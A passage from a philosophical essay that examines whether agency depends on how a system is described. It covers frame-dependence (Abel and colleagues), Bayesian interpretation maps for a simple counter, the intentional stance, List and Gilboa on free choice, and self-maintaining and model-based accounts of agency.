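People can agree on everything about a thermostat's wiring and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Perhaps the question has no answer until we specify how we are describing the thermostat. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and claim that any measurement of it must be relative to a *frame*, a set of choices about how to describe the system.

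### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues take their four conditions for agency largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires making a choice first.

| Condition | What we have to choose |
|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | Where its boundary lies |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which variables could be causes |
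| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful |
| It adapts its behaviour to its inputs | Which changes count as adapting |

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may or may not treat as part of the person, depending on the activity. To illustrate where an action originates, Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall's fall seems to originate in the ball and its operator, but Abel and colleagues point out that the causal method of Kenton and colleagues identifies agents only relative to a list of variables.

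It is too easy to describe a system as having goals. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need some principle for dismissing such goals. It is also easy to describe a system as adapting. The robot mouse's direction adapts to the cheese, even though the lookup table from the previous section never changes.

These examples don't all support the same kind of relativity. Moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about, so a person and a person with a stick could both be agents in every frame. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and don't rest their argument on the boundary alone. Two observers of the robot mouse can agree that its direction adapts and its table doesn't, and they only need to say which they mean. The choice of what makes a goal meaningful seems to belong to the definition of agency rather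 than the description of a system, just as moving the threshold for "tall" changes who counts as tall without changing anyone's height.

### Does relative agency follow?

Abel and colleagues argue that, once we have chosen a boundary, agency is the conjunction of the other three properties, so it must be relative too. This step isn't valid as it stands, because a conjunction of relative properties need not be relative. For example, whether a tree is to the left of a house depends on where we stand, and so does whether it is to the right. But the tree is never both at once, so "to the left and to the right of the house" is false wherever we stand.

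The step is valid if we can make the choices independently. Suppose that, for some thermostat, there are two reasonable ways to make each of the three remaining choices, and the thermostat meets each condition under only one of them. There are then eight frames, and the thermostat is an agent in exactly one. To show that a rock's agency is relative in this way, we would need a single frame in which the rock meets all the conditions. Abel and colleagues don't construct one, and they say they haven't given a formal proof of their main claim.

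Their argument better supports the weaker claim that we must specify a frame before we can measure agency. It doesn't follow that the result changes with the frame. We also need a frame to measure the speed of light in empty space, but the result is the same in every frame that isn't accelerating.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, which cites Abel and colleagues, contains a result that depends on how the system is described. As we saw, two ordinary thermostats don't form an agent if we track both temperature readings. Suppose each switches its heater on below 20 degrees, and we record only the average temperature. Rooms at 15 and 25 degrees have the same average as two rooms at 20, but one heater is on in the first case and none in the second. Given only the average, the pair no longer seems to follow a fixed rule, so the result no longer rules out an agent.

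Abel and colleagues also call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling agency relative. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 has a speed of 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are objective, and the first is more useful for working out when she will reach the dining car. Abel and colleagues accept that we need principles for choosing frames, but say it is unclear which principles are defensible.

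### What could a counter believe?

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) makes precise how freely we can attribute beliefs to a physical system. It considers a machine whose state changes when it receives an input. An *interpretation map* assigns each state a belief, which is a probability distribution over a hidden variable that the machine can't observe directly. The interpretation also includes a model of how the hidden variable produces the machine's inputs. It is consistent if, after each input, the new state's belief matches the result of updating the old state's belief on that input using Bayes' rule.

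One of their examples is a machine that stores only how many more observations of one kind it has received than of another. For instance, a counter could go up by 1 when a coin lands heads and down by 1 when it lands tails. We can interpret the counter as working out whether the coin lands heads two thirds of the time or one third. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2ⁿ to 1 when the counter shows n. But we could equally interpret it as working out whether the coin lands heads three quarters of the time or one quarter, in which case the odds are 3ⁿ to 1.

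| The counter shows | Belief that the coin favours heads (2/3 or 1/3) | Belief that the coin favours heads (3/4 or 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 27/28 |

Both interpretations are consistent, as are infinitely many others. However, we can't interpret the counter as deciding between a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time and a fair one. A head would then multiply the odds by 4/3 and a tail by 2/3, so one of each would multiply them by 8/9. But the counter would be back where it started, and the same state can't represent two different beliefs.

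Virgo and colleagues point out that we can test empirically whether an interpretation is consistent by measuring how the machine changes state. But we can't choose between consistent interpretations by studying only the machine's internal workings. They leave open whether a wider context could help, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

An interpretation also doesn't have to match the machine's surroundings. If we connect the counter to a door so that it goes up when someone enters and down when someone leaves, we can still interpret it as reasoning about a coin, with beliefs that are wrong but consistent.

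Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn, and some machines have no other. Suppose a counter with a finite number of states has a tiny chance of slipping to any of them at each step. Exact consistency requires all the states it might reach after an input to represent the same updated belief. Since it might reach any state, all its states must represent the same belief. So even a negligible amount of noise can rule out every nontrivial interpretation. This seems to be a weakness of the requirement, because we would normally say that a slightly unreliable counter still keeps count.

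### Adding goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions to these interpretations. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the chooser can't see the full state of the world. On their account, a system solves a POMDP if its states consistently represent beliefs about the hidden state and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. They define an agent as a system together with a problem it can be interpreted as solving, so the description is part of the agent.

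Suppose our counter displays "heads" when its number is positive and "tails" otherwise. If the number is 3, then under the interpretation with two thirds and one third, the next toss will be heads with probability 8/9 × 2/3 + 1/9 × 1/3, or about 0.63. "Heads" is the better guess, so we can interpret the counter as trying to predict the coin. If we swapped the two words on its display, we could interpret it as trying to be wrong, which is another case of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed goal.

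*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) interprets systems from their behaviour alone, attributing to each an environment it believes it is in and a kind of success it is trying to achieve at least once. Every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this sort. Any deterministic system also has an interpretation in which its actual behaviour is the *only* best behaviour, because we can suppose it believes that any deviation would permanently destroy its chance of success. Random behaviour can never be the only best behaviour, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do just as well.

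The beliefs we attribute can also depend on the goal we attribute. Suppose a lost hiker fires a flare that a ranger has a 90% chance of seeing. If he saw it, he has gone to the eastern hut, and if not, he is still at the western one. She can send one more signal, towards only one hut. She should choose the western one, because if the ranger is in the east he has already seen the flare. We could say that she thinks he is probably in the east and wants him to see at least one of her signals. We could also say that she is certain he is in the west and wants him to see this signal. Both interpretations fit her choice, but only the first describes what she believes.

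McGregor and colleagues call their result about deterministic systems a sort of "no-go theorem" because it shows that the existence of a goal that fits isn't enough to distinguish agents from other systems. They say their framework doesn't rank interpretations as better or more natural, and they doubt it is often useful to say that something believes it must act exactly as it does.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps with a result from control theory. Roughly, the result is that a controller able to cancel certain disturbances must contain a model of what produces them. This may help explain why it is natural to attribute beliefs to some systems, although it doesn't imply that a good controller has only one interpretation.

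### Choosing the description that predicts cheaply

Dennett suggests ranking interpretations of a system by how well they predict its behavior. He calls treating a system as having beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*, and he regards the patterns it picks out as real when it predicts well with little computation. If someone agrees to meet us for coffee next Tuesday, we can predict where she will be without knowing anything about the particles in her body, while predicting this from physics would require an enormous calculation.

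A falling stone, however, is easier to explain with Newton's laws from the start. Orseau and colleagues note that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola.

An example shows what makes a pattern real in this sense. Suppose a robot moves around a board of 100 squares and can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. Listing what it does on every square takes about 232 bits. If it always moves along its row to the charger's column and then up or down to the charger, we can describe its moves with a general rule for reaching any square, plus about 7 bits to name the charger's square. There are about 10⁷⁰ possible lists of moves, and only 100 of them follow this rule, one for each square the charger could be on. For most of the rest, we could invent a goal that fits perfectly, but describing it would take about as much space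 as listing the moves.

So although we decide which square to call the goal and which rule to use, we don't decide whether the goal gives us a shorter description. The advantage of a shorter description also depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues say that classifying a system as an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of explanation. A being with unlimited computing power might gain nothing from using the robot's goal to predict its moves. But the shorter description would still exist, and a being that ignored it would miss something true about the robot.

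Dennett's test is more demanding than Biehl and Virgo's consistency test, which can accept a goal that makes nothing easier to predict, as long as the goal fits the system. But Dennett's test can't rule out reversed goals because, as we saw, they are about as simple as the originals.

### Does decision theory need real options?

List thinks the case for agency goes beyond convenience. He argues that decision theory requires people to have more than one possible option, which gives us a reason to believe they do.

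Suppose someone faces three decisions in a row, each with two options, so that her decision tree has eight possible paths. The theory might identify one path as rational, but the other seven have to remain possible. If only one path were possible, recommending it would be trivial, and recommending any other would be asking for the impossible.

List argues that descriptions of what people choose also depend on this assumption. Recall the chooser who takes the apple when a banana and a coconut are also available. If she never had any alternative, we would have to say instead that only the apple was possible and that she falsely thought all three fruits were. An economist recording her choices would then need to know her false beliefs as well as what was in the bowl. If Alice took an apple and Bob a banana, we would normally say that they had the same options and different tastes. On this view,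 each had only the fruit they took, so it would be hard to say that they faced the same choice.

This shows that the usual interpretation of decision theory assumes options but gives no test for them. Someone has to specify what is possible before the theory can distinguish what is rational. We could draw a decision tree for the ball on the slope, with a branch for every mark where it might come to rest, and call the lowest mark the rational choice. The mathematics would work just as well as it does for an agent.

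List therefore adds an argument from outside the theory. We can explain and predict human behaviour reasonably well, but only by treating people as agents who choose between options. In science, if our best explanations require something, we usually take this as provisional evidence that it exists. Nobody has seen gravity or the Higgs boson directly, but physicists accept both because they explain what we do observe. List argues we should treat free choice the same way. He accepts that physics doesn't include free choice, but points out that it doesn't include universities or economies either.

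I think this is a good reason to take agency seriously at the level of whole people, but it is less decisive about whether they have options. We may be able to explain why Alice took the apple by saying that she preferred it and would have taken the banana if her tastes had been different. This explanation doesn't obviously require that she could have taken the banana with the tastes she had. List explicitly wants this stronger possibility, so he needs our explanations to require it.

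Whether agency is indispensable also depends on what we are trying to explain. List claims that we can't explain consumers' choices without it. This is plausible for a particular shopper, but Becker's random consumers produce the same average demand as careful ones. If we only want to explain why average purchases fell when the price rose, we may not need to refer to anyone's preferences.

### Gilboa's necessary illusion

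The economist Itzhak Gilboa agrees that we need the idea of free choice to make decisions, but he thinks free choice is an illusion. In a 2007 paper that List quotes, he argues that two requirements of rationality conflict. When we decide, we have to consider what would happen if we chose differently, but we should also learn from experience, including experience of ourselves. Gilboa knows that he will prefer not to jump out of the window. So to see himself as free to jump, he has to set aside that knowledge and treat as possible something he knows is impossible.

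List replies that being predictable is different from having no alternative. He doesn't drink alcohol, so anyone who knows him well can predict that he won't order it in a bar. He could still order a beer, although this would be irrational given his preferences. We predict his order from what he wants, whereas we predict an eclipse from laws that allow only one outcome. Random orders wouldn't show that he has free will either, since solar flares are also hard to predict and the sun has no free will.

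List's reply seems right if "possible" means "open to the person", because knowing that you won't do something isn't the same as being unable to do it. But Gilboa seems to use "possible" to mean "compatible with everything the person knows". In this sense, if List knows he won't order a beer, then his ordering one is impossible, even though the bar sells beer and he can afford one. Both can therefore agree that List considers an option he knows he won't take.

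That doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because Gilboa says free will would be problematic even if the world weren't deterministic. But we don't have to resolve it to use a decision tree. Someone who thinks the branches are real and someone who thinks they are a necessary fiction will draw the same tree and give the same advice, so we can't use the tree to determine which of them is right.

### Agents that maintain themselves

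So far, an observer has chosen the boundary and the goal, but some theorists think that certain systems determine both through their own organisation. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require that an agent define its own individuality, be an active source of activity in its environment, and regulate this activity according to norms. They also hold that an agent helps to sustain itself by regulating its interactions with its surroundings. Abel and colleagues turn the three requirements into four by treating goals and adaptation separately.

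Bacteria meet these conditions. A bacterium builds its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that build it, so the boundary isn't just one that a biologist has chosen to draw. If the bacterium swims towards sugar, we also have a reason to call this success, because without food it would eventually fall apart. A rock that rolls to the bottom of a hill doesn't need to be there to stay intact.

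This is a good answer to the claim that all boundaries and goals are arbitrary. We still have to describe the bacterium in enough detail to see its membrane, and watch it for long enough to see it maintain itself, but we can't make a rock maintain itself by describing it differently. The answer is less helpful when applied to people, who often pursue goals that have nothing to do with survival. Jane's need to stay alive doesn't settle whether her urge to drink is part of her. The answer also excludes anything that doesn't maintain itself, such as a chess program, and someone who defines agency by the pursuit of goals may see no reason to exclude such things.

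### Agents that model their surroundings

*A minimalist account of agency in physics*, by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, proposes a less demanding definition, in which an agent is a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting inputs into categories is enough for a minimal model. More complex agents also have feedback between their models, use their own history, or simulate situations they have never encountered.

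Their definition requires an agent to have more than one degree of freedom, since something with no internal structure can't organise information. They don't think this is sufficient, because the parts also have to interact in the right way. They allow that a single electron could in principle be an agent if it used its position and spin to categorise its surroundings, though they admit this is counterintuitive.

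Barzegar and colleagues accept that agency depends on a frame, calling their account "eminently perspectival". An atom could qualify as an agent if we regard it as made of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing without parts. We may also find agency in individual ants or in the whole anthill, depending on the scale we choose.

These two examples seem different to me. The ants and the anthill are different systems, so both could be agents. With the atom, we are describing one system in more or less detail. A description that leaves out the atom's parts can't show that it is an agent, but leaving them out doesn't stop it from being one, just as a car doesn't lose its engine when we draw only the outside. Barzegar and colleagues could reply that we only ever know a system through some theory of it. But that applies equally to engines, and we don't usually conclude that whether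 a car has one depends on perspective.

### Looking inside

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in 2026, also defines an agent by its internal architecture. It lists seven capacities: representing the environment and its options, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, deciding, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, so a system has a profile instead of a single score. A nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency. A sponge larva has somewhat more, because it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef.

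In another of Chai and Railton's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering around it, and switches itself on when there is enough dust. They say it is fundamentally different from a speck of dust blown around by draughts, even if the two move in similar patterns. Their approach has an advantage over tests that use only behaviour, because we can open the vacuum cleaner and find something that changes as it explores, which we wouldn't find in the speck of dust.

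Profiles also make some disagreements less important. Someone who requires planning will say the larva isn't an agent, and someone who requires only goals may say it is, but they can agree on its profile. This works only if they agree on each capacity, and some capacities depend on where we draw the system's boundary. The vacuum cleaner runs without outside control if we treat its program as part of it, but not if we treat the program as the manufacturer's continuing instructions.

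Finding a map inside the vacuum cleaner also involves interpretation, because its memory contains only electrical charges. We could read the charges as a map of the room, or as a map of the room's mirror image if we also swap "left" and "right" when interpreting the signals to the wheels. Both readings would fit everything the machine does. But neither would work if nothing in the memory varied with the layout of the room.
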